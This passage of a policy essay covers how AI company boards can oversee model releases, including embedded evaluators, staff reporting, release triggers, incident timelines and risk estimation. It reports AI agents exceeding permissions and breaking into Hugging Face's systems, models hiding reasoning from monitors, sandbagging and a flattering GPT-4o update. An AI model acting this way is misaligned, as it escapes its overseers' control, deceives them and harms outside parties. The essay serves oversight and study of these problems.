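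In criticism published in May, METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had had only the report to go on. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Claude Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. Nobody had that evidence on launch day, so a director who read only the report would have reached the right answer without a good reason for it.

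METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists material the reviewers already had from a previous review, including five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The gap was no shorter for Anthropic's August report, which covered its models up to 15 July. METR's *Updates* date the reviews of two of the report's sections to 20 October and 5 November. A review that comes nearly four months later can improve the next report, but it is too late to help a committee decide about a model that is about to launch.

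Tests before a launch are more useful for that purpose. METR tested both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. A committee can get such results in time for its decision, and it should ask for the evaluator's own write-up, because a summary by management would leave it relying on management's account again.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

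| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | An agreed subject for each assessor |
| Access to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside a few closed categories | Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and can suggest others |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may remove confidential information; under Apollo's terms this can include evidence for a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot object just because a finding is unfavourable |
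| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction | Assessors publish their findings, but Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The most important difference is how evaluators can talk to staff. At Anthropic, an engineer who is worried about a test can walk over to METR's desks and say so. At OpenAI, if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer who wants to raise a concern quietly would probably not bother. The assessors also don't have access to Slack, where employees discuss their work.

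Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. That is a useful protection, although readers would have to guess what was behind the refusal.

OpenAI told WXPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Its approach has an advantage, because a team with a narrow question is more likely to finish than one told to look at everything. Apollo's six researchers have four months to test four specific claims, such as whether training rewarded a model for working against its developers. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*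 quotes a security consultant, Jacob Krell, who expects METR's six people at Anthropic to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

However, OpenAI helped choose the questions. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, but the first phase covers one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of certain safety tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi notes that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is what a board committee would most want to know. A second Transluce project, planned for early 2027, comes closest because it will include information on how test results affect release decisions.

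METR also has no access to Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged documents or model designs. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that evaluators, who may also work for other companies, could leak the designs, but it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. Most evaluators get much less access than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

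Both companies choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that causes too much trouble may not be invited back. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. METR is better protected than most evaluators because it takes no money from AI companies, though it acknowledges using large amounts of free computing credit from them. It also depends on the companies for access to their models, which donations cannot replace.

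An embedded evaluator could be the best-informed outsider available to a committee, and could know about a planned launch weeks ahead. But the published descriptions of both programmes are about public reports, most of which will come out after the decisions they concern. A committee could get the information in time by inviting the evaluators to brief it before each major release, with no executives in the room. Redaction should not prevent this, because it is meant to keep secrets from rivals and the public, not from directors.

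### Reports from Anthropic's staff

Employees usually know about a problem first. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they prefer. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer, and they can take a complaint about the officer to a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation, and to tell the board promptly if it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk. The board also receives a quarterly update on all reports, confirmed or not.

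Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday that the tests for Thursday's launch used an old version of the filter. If the investigators confirm this by Wednesday, the directors can hear about it before the launch. But if the investigation is still open on Thursday, the policy doesn't require anyone to tell the directors until the next quarterly update. A better rule would send any unresolved report about a model to the committee before that model's release.

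The channel also covers only breaches of the policy. An engineer who believes that the company followed every step but is still about to release a dangerous model has no breach to report. Anthropic's current policy contains fewer firm commitments than earlier versions, so there are fewer possible breaches to report.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the complete Risk Reports, which makes it harder for a mistake or a self-serving omission to go unnoticed. The company also says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

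### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 8 October they published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, other board members, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they could share with outside experts. They also asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor how its models reason.

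Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking its intellectual property.

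OpenAI told Wang that she had lost her job for opening an executive's email, according to Financial Express. She replied that she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and had told the executive at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI's research leaders replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

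Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, including safety staff, but an employer that wanted to get rid of a critic could give the same explanation. The committee is one of the few bodies that could settle the matter, because it could ask for the investigation file and talk to both sides. The research leaders, who had defended the dismissals, wrote the public reply to the letter and did not mention any review by the directors.

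The case matters for the flow of information even if OpenAI was justified. According to the letter, Balesni had coordinated with board members and received their support, so at least one researcher had been talking to directors without waiting for a formal meeting. The directors have now lost that source, and the remaining researchers have a reason to be more careful. OpenAI could reassure them by requiring the committee to hear from any safety researcher before their dismissal takes effect. This would apply a milder form of the Basel rule on dismissing chief risk officers to more junior staff.

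### When staff talk to the press

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

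Six days later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It is not publicly known whether the staff's doubts contributed to the pause, and the directors may well have heard them months before. But some of the two dozen people who described their worries to a journalist had probably concluded that the internal channels were too slow or too risky.

The report also described a problem that no reporting channel can solve. Some of the most advanced internal models apparently hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, expected much smarter models to "be able to trick us successfully." If a model has misled its testers, the committee's analysts, the auditors and METR may all pass on the same mistake in good faith. A committee should therefore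 ask how the test results would have differed if the model had been hiding something. If they would have been the same, the committee should treat that as a reason to wait.

A much simpler way to learn about ordinary doubts would be for the committee to ask everyone who tested the model, before each major release, whether they would release it and why, and to have the answers sent straight to the directors. This would take a day, and the answers would arrive before the decision. It would work less well in a team of five, where the head of testing could easily guess who wrote what.

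## What must come before the committee, and its standing agenda

A committee with good staff and honest reports can still miss a release if nobody has to bring it to a meeting. Companies can prevent this with triggers, which are events that require a review. The best triggers are events that anyone can check, such as a model getting access to the internet for the first time. It is much harder to check whether a model is "significantly more capable", because somebody has to test it first, and the people closest to the model usually want to ship it.

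OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves a lot to judgement. It requires a review if a new or updated release could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include significant agents that only OpenAI staff will use, and changes such as publishing a model's weights or letting customers retrain it. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

The definitions below leave less room for argument. They are suggestions, not any developer's rules.

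| Trigger | Suggested definition |
|---|---|
| New model | A newly trained model that anyone outside its development team will use, whatever the company calls it |
| Material update | A change to a released model's training, tools or computing power that could alter what it can do or how it behaves |
| Wider access | New users, partners or countries, a looser filter, or publication of the weights |
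| Internal deployment | The first use by staff outside the development team, or the model's first access to the internet, the company's code or its messages |
| Crossed threshold | Test results that show a model has reached a capability threshold, or that cannot rule it out |
| Incident | A model exceeding its permissions or a safeguard failing, even if nobody suffers any harm |
| Restart | Resuming any training, testing or access that someone stopped for safety reasons |

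When a trigger occurs, the team in charge must notify someone outside the team and wait for an answer, but the whole committee need not meet. For a minor update, the person notified might be an analyst who works for the risk officer. After a serious incident, the team would stop the work before writing the notice.

### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed OpenAI's models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Fortune (2023) traced one Indian user's complaint about the test chatbot's replies to 23 November 2022, almost four months before OpenAI launched GPT-4.

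OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's summary of a New Yorker investigation. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 and later confirmed that it had. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress who wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety record, cited the test as a sign that the company put profit first.

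A rule already required review in this case, and Microsoft ignored it. OpenAI could not enforce the rule through its own launch process because Microsoft had the model and the customers. The contract with every partner that can run the model therefore has to require review before access is widened, with a penalty for ignoring the requirement. The requirement should also cover anything a partner calls a test if members of the public are using the model.

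The directors' ignorance of the breach was a separate failure. They relied on Altman, the chief executive, to tell them, and he didn't. His silence would have mattered much less if the safety board's secretary had been required to report every unapproved release to the directors.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The next dispute was about whether a model needed review at all. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a deposition for *Musk v. Altman* that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Techyes (2026) adds that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel. Earlier reporting identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

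Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", and Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers. A simple rule would have worked whether or not he did. A lawyer who thinks a model is exempt writes and signs a one-page explanation and sends it to the committee's chair before the launch, so nobody has to rely on one executive's account of what another said.

OpenAI's current framework is an improvement because it gives unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group, although management still appoints the group's members.

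*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in winter 2022 Altman also told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. A register of approvals that directors could open themselves would have quickly shown the error.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, agreed with bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to roll back the update three days later.

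OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

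A reviewer who looked only for dangerous abilities would have approved the update too, since it didn't help anyone make a weapon. The definition of a material update therefore has to include changes in behaviour. A new training signal is easy to check for, and would have been reason enough to have someone outside the team review this update. That person could have read the testers' comments in an afternoon and asked why nobody had followed them up.

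After the episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even if it could not measure them well. In September 2026, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved.

When a company decides who reviews an update, it should consider how many people use the model as well as what the model can do. A bad update to ChatGPT reaches hundreds of millions of people over a weekend, some of them in a fragile state. Debating every change in a chatbot's tone would still waste directors' time.

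The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the kind of safety report it had published for earlier models, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that in tests by SplxAI, a company that sells such testing, GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse. OpenAI may have been right that the model posed no severe risk. But if a company can avoid publishing a safety report by deciding that a new model isn't "frontier", the word needs a definition that the product team doesn't control.

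### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had several chances to stop the work that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the decision of 27 June, and Not For Private Gain gives the date of the restart.

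| Date | What happened | Who knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | AI agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the agents | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents had overloaded an internal service | The leaders of the response did not know about the agents' message board |
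| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed | OpenAI has not named who approved this |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations, and the next day it linked them to the break-in | OpenAI's security staff |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review |

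The decision to restart the evaluations was the last good chance to prevent the break-in, because the agents got into Hugging Face's systems four days later. The people handling the July incident did not know what another team had seen in May. If restarts had required committee review, they would have had to write down what had gone wrong and what had changed since, and ask other teams whether they had seen anything similar. Learning what the other team had seen might well have led them to keep the evaluations switched off.

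The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, but the staff on call had one alert and could not see the whole pattern. An incident trigger would have required them to pass the alert to someone who might have been able to see it.

OpenAI's directors probably would not have understood the early evidence better than its security leaders did. Notifying the committee in June would have helped mainly by making someone collect what the different teams knew.

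It is not publicly known what the committee heard before 21 July. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on stricter controls over its research systems. Hugging Face had by then reported the attack to the police.

### Stopping and restarting work

After the break-in, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then reviewed each piece of work separately before allowing that work to resume, giving priority to work on safety. Restart reviews should follow this example, though OpenAI did not say who gave the final approval in each case.

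The threshold trigger worked better than the others that summer. OpenAI's framework already committed it to slow Astra's development when the alarm over the model came in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company did so and also voluntarily told the Trump administration. Fortune (2026) called the summer's pause the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company had agreed in advance what a crossed threshold would mean, whereas the staff on call in June had to work out how serious the alert was.

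OpenAI has since given them a clearer rule. The most serious alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If these teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue, as it is under NASA's normal rule for a launch.

ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days. The company has also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

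Stopping work is getting easier, but restarting it needs more care. OpenAI promised in August to make clearer who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, without naming those people publicly. A sensible rule would let any engineer on call stop a run, but let only someone who isn't responsible for its results restart it. Stopping a run needlessly wastes some hours of the company's computing, while restarting one wrongly can do much greater harm to other people.

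OpenAI has also tightened its rules on internal deployment, where a model may get access to the company's code, infrastructure and Slack messages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before outsiders can use it. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in these reviews but doesn't have to. Under a stricter trigger, the reviewers would at least have to tell the group which models they had passed.

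### The standing agenda

Triggers work for single events, but many problems develop slowly, without any one event that somebody would have to report. A committee therefore also needs a standing agenda, a list of subjects it covers at every regular meeting. The agenda below draws on the cases and rules from AI developers, banks and NASA.

| Item | Who supplies it | Why it belongs on the list |
|---|---|---|
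| Incidents and near misses | Safety and security staff on call | OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in |
| Models nearing a threshold | The testing team | OpenAI had written no standard for Critical models when it needed one for Astra |
| Internal deployments | The risk officer, from access records | California's law covers extensive internal use, and most of OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026 arose inside the company |
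| Open conditions on past approvals | The committee's secretary | OpenAI must record what would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk, so somebody has to watch for it |
| Exceptions and overrides | Whoever granted them | Before the Challenger accident, a NASA manager waived a launch constraint six times without senior managers knowing |
| Staff reports | The people who run the reporting channel | California requires large developers to share these reports with directors every quarter |
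| Outside findings | The evaluators themselves | METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report after Anthropic's directors had received it |
| Forecasts of coming models | Research leaders | Directors need time to agree on limits before a launch team is waiting |
| Time with the risk officer, without management | The risk officer | The Basel Committee gives bank risk officers this right |

The agenda item on near misses should list every serious alert after which someone chose to carry on, with the reason. A list of confirmed incidents would have left out the alert of 27 June, because the staff on call decided it didn't justify stopping. A large developer may get thousands of minor alerts a month, so an analyst could add twenty chosen at random from those that staff dismissed.

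For internal deployments, the committee needs a table of every model in use inside the company, showing who can use each one and what it can access. New entries should be easy to spot. If a model was confined to a sealed test system last month and is editing the company's code this month, directors who aren't engineers can see the change in the table and ask who approved it.

Open conditions tend to be forgotten after a launch, as teams move on to the next model. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception makes sense if the older model is about to be withdrawn, but older models often stay on sale, and at the release pace of autumn 2026 a more capable one was usually about to arrive. The committee should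 keep its own list of conditions, with a date and a named person for each, and close each one only after somebody outside the product team has checked it.

Forecasts are uncertain, but they only need to be accurate enough to show which work to start. OpenAI already asks its Safety Advisory Group to recommend longer-term investments that upcoming models will need, and it starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. If a forecast in early 2026 had shown a fair chance of a Critical model by the autumn, directors could have asked for the missing standard while there was still time to write it without rushing.

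Outside evaluators should present their own findings to the committee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a procedure for resolving disputes and a disclosure period before publication. The committee should hear about a disputed finding before the dispute is resolved.

Nine items are a lot for part-time directors, and compulsory items could crowd out real monitoring, as they do at banks. Most items can be one-page papers that members read beforehand and discuss only if something worries them. Release decisions and the private meeting with the risk officer need guaranteed time. It is better to hold the private meeting first, because companies tend to cut the last item when a meeting runs over.

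Monthly meetings would be a reasonable start, since the quarterly minimum for banks is not frequent enough for an AI developer. But only 24 days passed between the June alert and OpenAI's disclosure, so even a monthly committee could have had no meeting in that time without a rule that triggered an extra one.

### A calendar for one release

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that may have reached the developer's biology threshold. The release needs approval from a board committee of five directors. At least three members must attend for a decision to count, including one who can judge the technical evidence. Executives may attend but don't count towards this quorum. Approval needs three votes, however many members attend.

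| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 days before launch | Research leaders give notice of the release. The committee agrees on the limits the model must meet |
| 45 days before | The testing team submits its plan. The product team names an older model to launch if the new one fails |
| 30 days before | Testing of a nearly final version begins, and outside evaluators get access |
| 14 days before | Papers are due: test results, a report on safeguards, the risk officer's written opinion, the outside evaluators' own report, and the testers' answers on whether they would release the model |
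| 10 days before | Each member of the executive review group signs "go" or "no-go", with reasons |
| 7 days before | The committee meets and decides |
| 2 days before | An analyst outside the product team checks the conditions, and checks that the model is the one the team tested |
| Launch day | The first customers get access |
| 7 days after | The committee receives the first figures on failed safeguards and unauthorised actions |
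| 14 days after | More customers get access, unless the figures exceed the agreed limits |
| 30 days after | The committee reviews the release and decides which conditions to close |

An older model that has already been tested gives the company something to launch if tests of the new one go badly. Without this fallback, a committee that rejects the new model also cancels a launch event for which the company has already sent invitations. OpenAI had a "fallback plan" for the original launch of GPT-4o in 2024, according to the Sun Journal. Its leaders knew that testing time would be short, so they agreed to launch an earlier, tested version if the results were alarming. The testers began dry runs a few weeks ahead and warned the Safety Advisory Group that a review was coming.

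In this example, the review group votes five to two for release. The two members who sign "no-go" point out that the biology filter fails more often in Portuguese than in English. Their signed pages go to the committee with the other papers.

Three of the four directors at the meeting vote for release on two conditions. The fourth votes against because nobody has tested the model on tasks longer than ten hours, and the minutes record this director's name and reason. The first condition is that testers get past the filter no more than five times in 5,000 attempts in each of eight languages. If the filter fails this test in any language, the company must block advanced biology questions in that language. The second condition is that only business customers the company has vetted can use the model in the first two weeks.

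Two days before launch, the analyst finds 19 failures in Portuguese and fewer than five in every other language. The company blocks advanced biology questions in Portuguese and launches on time. No emergency meeting is needed, because the committee had written down both the limit on failures and the consequence of exceeding it. If it had only asked for "improvements in other languages", the product team could have fixed only Spanish and truthfully reported progress.

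The dissenting director loses the vote but still has some influence. The company can test the model on longer tasks during the two restricted weeks and have the results ready when the committee meets again after 30 days. If the model does badly, the minutes will show that somebody raised the problem in time.

Developers often change a model late, which is the main weakness of a calendar like this. Suppose engineers add a tool five days before launch. The change counts as a material update, so the risk officer has to decide whether the old test results still apply. If they don't, the company can leave out the tool, postpone the launch or use the older model. Teams will dislike this rule, but without it the company may release a different model from the one the committee approved.

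Poor attendance can also delay a launch. If only two directors can come, the committee can't approve anything, even if nobody objects. The company should allow members to join by video and set the meeting date when it gives notice of the release. It should not lower the quorum for a busy week, since that is when a second opinion is most useful.

### When releases come every few weeks

Sixty days is a long time for OpenAI, which rejected a successor to GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after launching Astra. If a company released a model every four weeks and followed the whole calendar each time, from two months before launch to one month after, it would have about three releases under review at once, and directors with other jobs could not read all the papers properly.

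The company could release fewer models. After OpenAI withdrew the successor, thezvi argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the release cycle had become too fast and that the world could do without one version. That is a fair point about the most powerful models, but it is less convincing for updates that fix a fault, because a slow review leaves people using the worse model.

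OpenAI has relied partly on automation. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, and quoted Johannes Heidecke, who then led its preparedness work, as saying that automation helped it strike "a good balance". Automated tests save time and make it possible to test minor updates that would otherwise go untested, but people still need time to think about surprising results. The GPT-4o update passed its automated tests, and the useful warning came from people who had talked to the model.

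Delegating by risk tier is a more promising answer. The committee decides the most dangerous cases itself and leaves the others to people below it, but it can take back a case it has delegated.

| Tier | Typical releases | Who reviews and approves | What the committee receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A cheaper version with the same abilities, behaviour and users | The risk officer's staff, within two days | A monthly list and a random sample of the decisions |
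| Middle | A new training signal, new tools, or wider use inside the company, with all abilities well below a threshold | The executive review group | Notice five days ahead; any two members can bring the case to the full committee |
| High | A model at or near a threshold, published weights, or a restart after a serious incident | The board committee | The full papers |

If a company makes fifty release decisions a year, perhaps thirty-five would be in the low tier, ten in the middle and five in the high. The directors would then read full papers about once every ten weeks. For high-tier releases, management would still make the final decision to launch, but it would need the committee's approval first.

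OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse the ones it has already tested. A committee could approve a biology filter once, for models up to a stated level of ability, and management would then only need to show that each new model stays within that level. A bank's board similarly sets limits and lets managers work within them.

The risk officer should assign the tier, and doubtful cases should go to the higher one. A product team will tend to see its own update as routine, and the argument over GPT-4 Turbo showed the risk of giving a chief executive a say in whether a review applies. Product teams could also split a large change into several small ones, so the monthly list should show which changes belong together.

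Small changes add up. If each of ten updates makes a model 5% better at solving laboratory problems, none of them looks important, but the last version is about 63% better than the one the committee approved. OpenAI's framework is exposed to this problem because a model adapted from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. The reviewer should therefore compare each update with the last version that went through a full review, not with the version just before it.

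Nobody should need approval for steps that make a model safer, such as withdrawing an update, tightening a filter or closing a dangerous customer's account. OpenAI's framework has a fast track that lets the Safety Advisory Group deal urgently with a severe, fast-developing risk. A similar route for launches would be much harder to justify, because product teams always have a reason to hurry.

Finally, an objection from any expert tester could move a release up one tier. In April 2025 this would have sent the GPT-4o update to the board committee, or at least to senior staff with no stake in launching it that Friday. Some objections will be wrong, and the company will then have delayed a harmless update by a few days.

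## Deciding when the risk is hard to quantify

A committee could judge a release much more easily if it had a reliable estimate of the risk. If analysts could show that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe in its first year, the directors could check this against a limit they had set beforehand. They could also compare the risk of releasing the model to vetted customers with the risk of releasing it to everyone, and they would notice if risk increased gradually across models. If the estimate rose to 1 in 2,000 over five models, while each launch team called its own model only slightly riskier than the last, the directors would ask how much more risk the company planned to accept.

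### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators in America and Europe require that any failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft have less than a one in a billion chance of happening per flight hour. They derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of these accidents. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has around a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the risk among them.

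Nobody can check the figure by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each in the air for 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead measure how often pumps, sensors and computers fail, then calculate how often a fatal combination would occur. They also have to make assumptions about how people will react. In its analysis of the 737 Max, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counter a fault in a new flight-control system. That system misfired on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

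The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one event per 10,000 years of operation. Analysts calculate a plant's risk by tracing chains of failures, such as a power cut followed by the loss of the backup generators. Real accidents allow a rough check on these calculations. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged five cores. That is one per 4,000 years, or two and a half times the benchmark rate, although only one of the five reactors was in the United States. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators. When one event can disable several parts at once, multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates the risk.

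These targets are therefore less solid than they look, but decades of records on parts and accidents stand behind them.

### Why AI risks resist measurement

Unlike a bank, an AI developer has no record of past losses to work from. A few years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the next model is safe, especially when that model is more capable than the earlier ones.

Models also change faster than anyone can collect data on them, and developers usually replace one within a year. Tests become less informative as models improve, too. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

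Attackers adapt, unlike valves and pumps. A filter that stopped nearly every attack in March may fail in April because somebody has posted a new way around it online, even though neither the filter nor the model has changed.

Unlike an aircraft engine, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic thinks this may happen more often than its researchers can detect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. For instance, a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

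The failures that matter most can be too rare for an ordinary test to find. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which a model had broken into real systems. A test of 1,000 similar runs would have had a 98% chance of finding none. There may also have been more than three. Congressman Casar's office asked Anthropic in a letter whether it could now confirm that there were no others.

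Even a perfect measurement of how well a safeguard works would not show whether the company had switched it on. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover certain contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anyone calculating the risk in February 2026 would have assumed the filters were running on those conversations.

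### What a clean test result supports

If a model passes *n* tests without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. A model with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing all *n* tests, and the bound is the highest *p* for which that chance is at least 5%. For small *p*, the chance is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>, which equals 0.05 when *pn* is about 3.

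| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Passing 10,000 tests only puts an upper bound on a model's failure rate. The model may never fail, but the tests can't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The company can accept that many rude answers. But if even one failure could help somebody start an epidemic, the test results give the company almost no basis for deciding whether to release the model.

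The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. Suppose 1% of a model's uses are tasks that run overnight, and the testers never tried one. A billion uses would include 10 million such tasks. If the model failed at one in a hundred of them, it would fail 100,000 times, and a million tests of shorter tasks without a failure would not have revealed the problem.

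Attackers make the sample even less representative because they look for the few prompts that work. Reusing a test causes a similar problem. If engineers fix every failure and rerun the same questions, a clean result mainly shows that they fixed those failures.

A committee should ask how the testers chose the tests before asking how many they ran. It can also ask for figures on less serious events that happen more often, such as attempts to get round a restriction. A team can measure a rate of one in 200 with a few thousand runs. Estimating the chance of a disaster from that rate still requires judgement.

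### A disagreement worth a billion dollars

Suppose a launch would bring benefits worth $200 million to the company and its customers, and the only serious danger is a harm that would cost $100 billion. One director puts the chance of that harm at 1 in 10,000, while another puts it at 1 in 100.

The optimistic director estimates the expected harm at $10 million, which makes the launch clearly worthwhile, while the pessimistic director estimates it at $1 billion, five times the benefit. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and with no record of past losses, neither can show that the other's estimate is wrong.

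Averaging the two probabilities doesn't settle the decision, because the result depends on which kind of average is used, a choice few directors would think to question. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which makes the expected harm $505 million, too high to launch. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric average instead, which here is 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is then $100 million, low enough to launch.

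Working out the break-even point helps. The launch is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 1 in 500, because $200 million is one five-hundredth of $100 billion. The directors then need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below 1 in 500, not on an exact number. They may still disagree, but about a narrower question.

They can also look for an option that both would accept. For example, an extra safeguard might cost $30 million and cut the danger by 90%.

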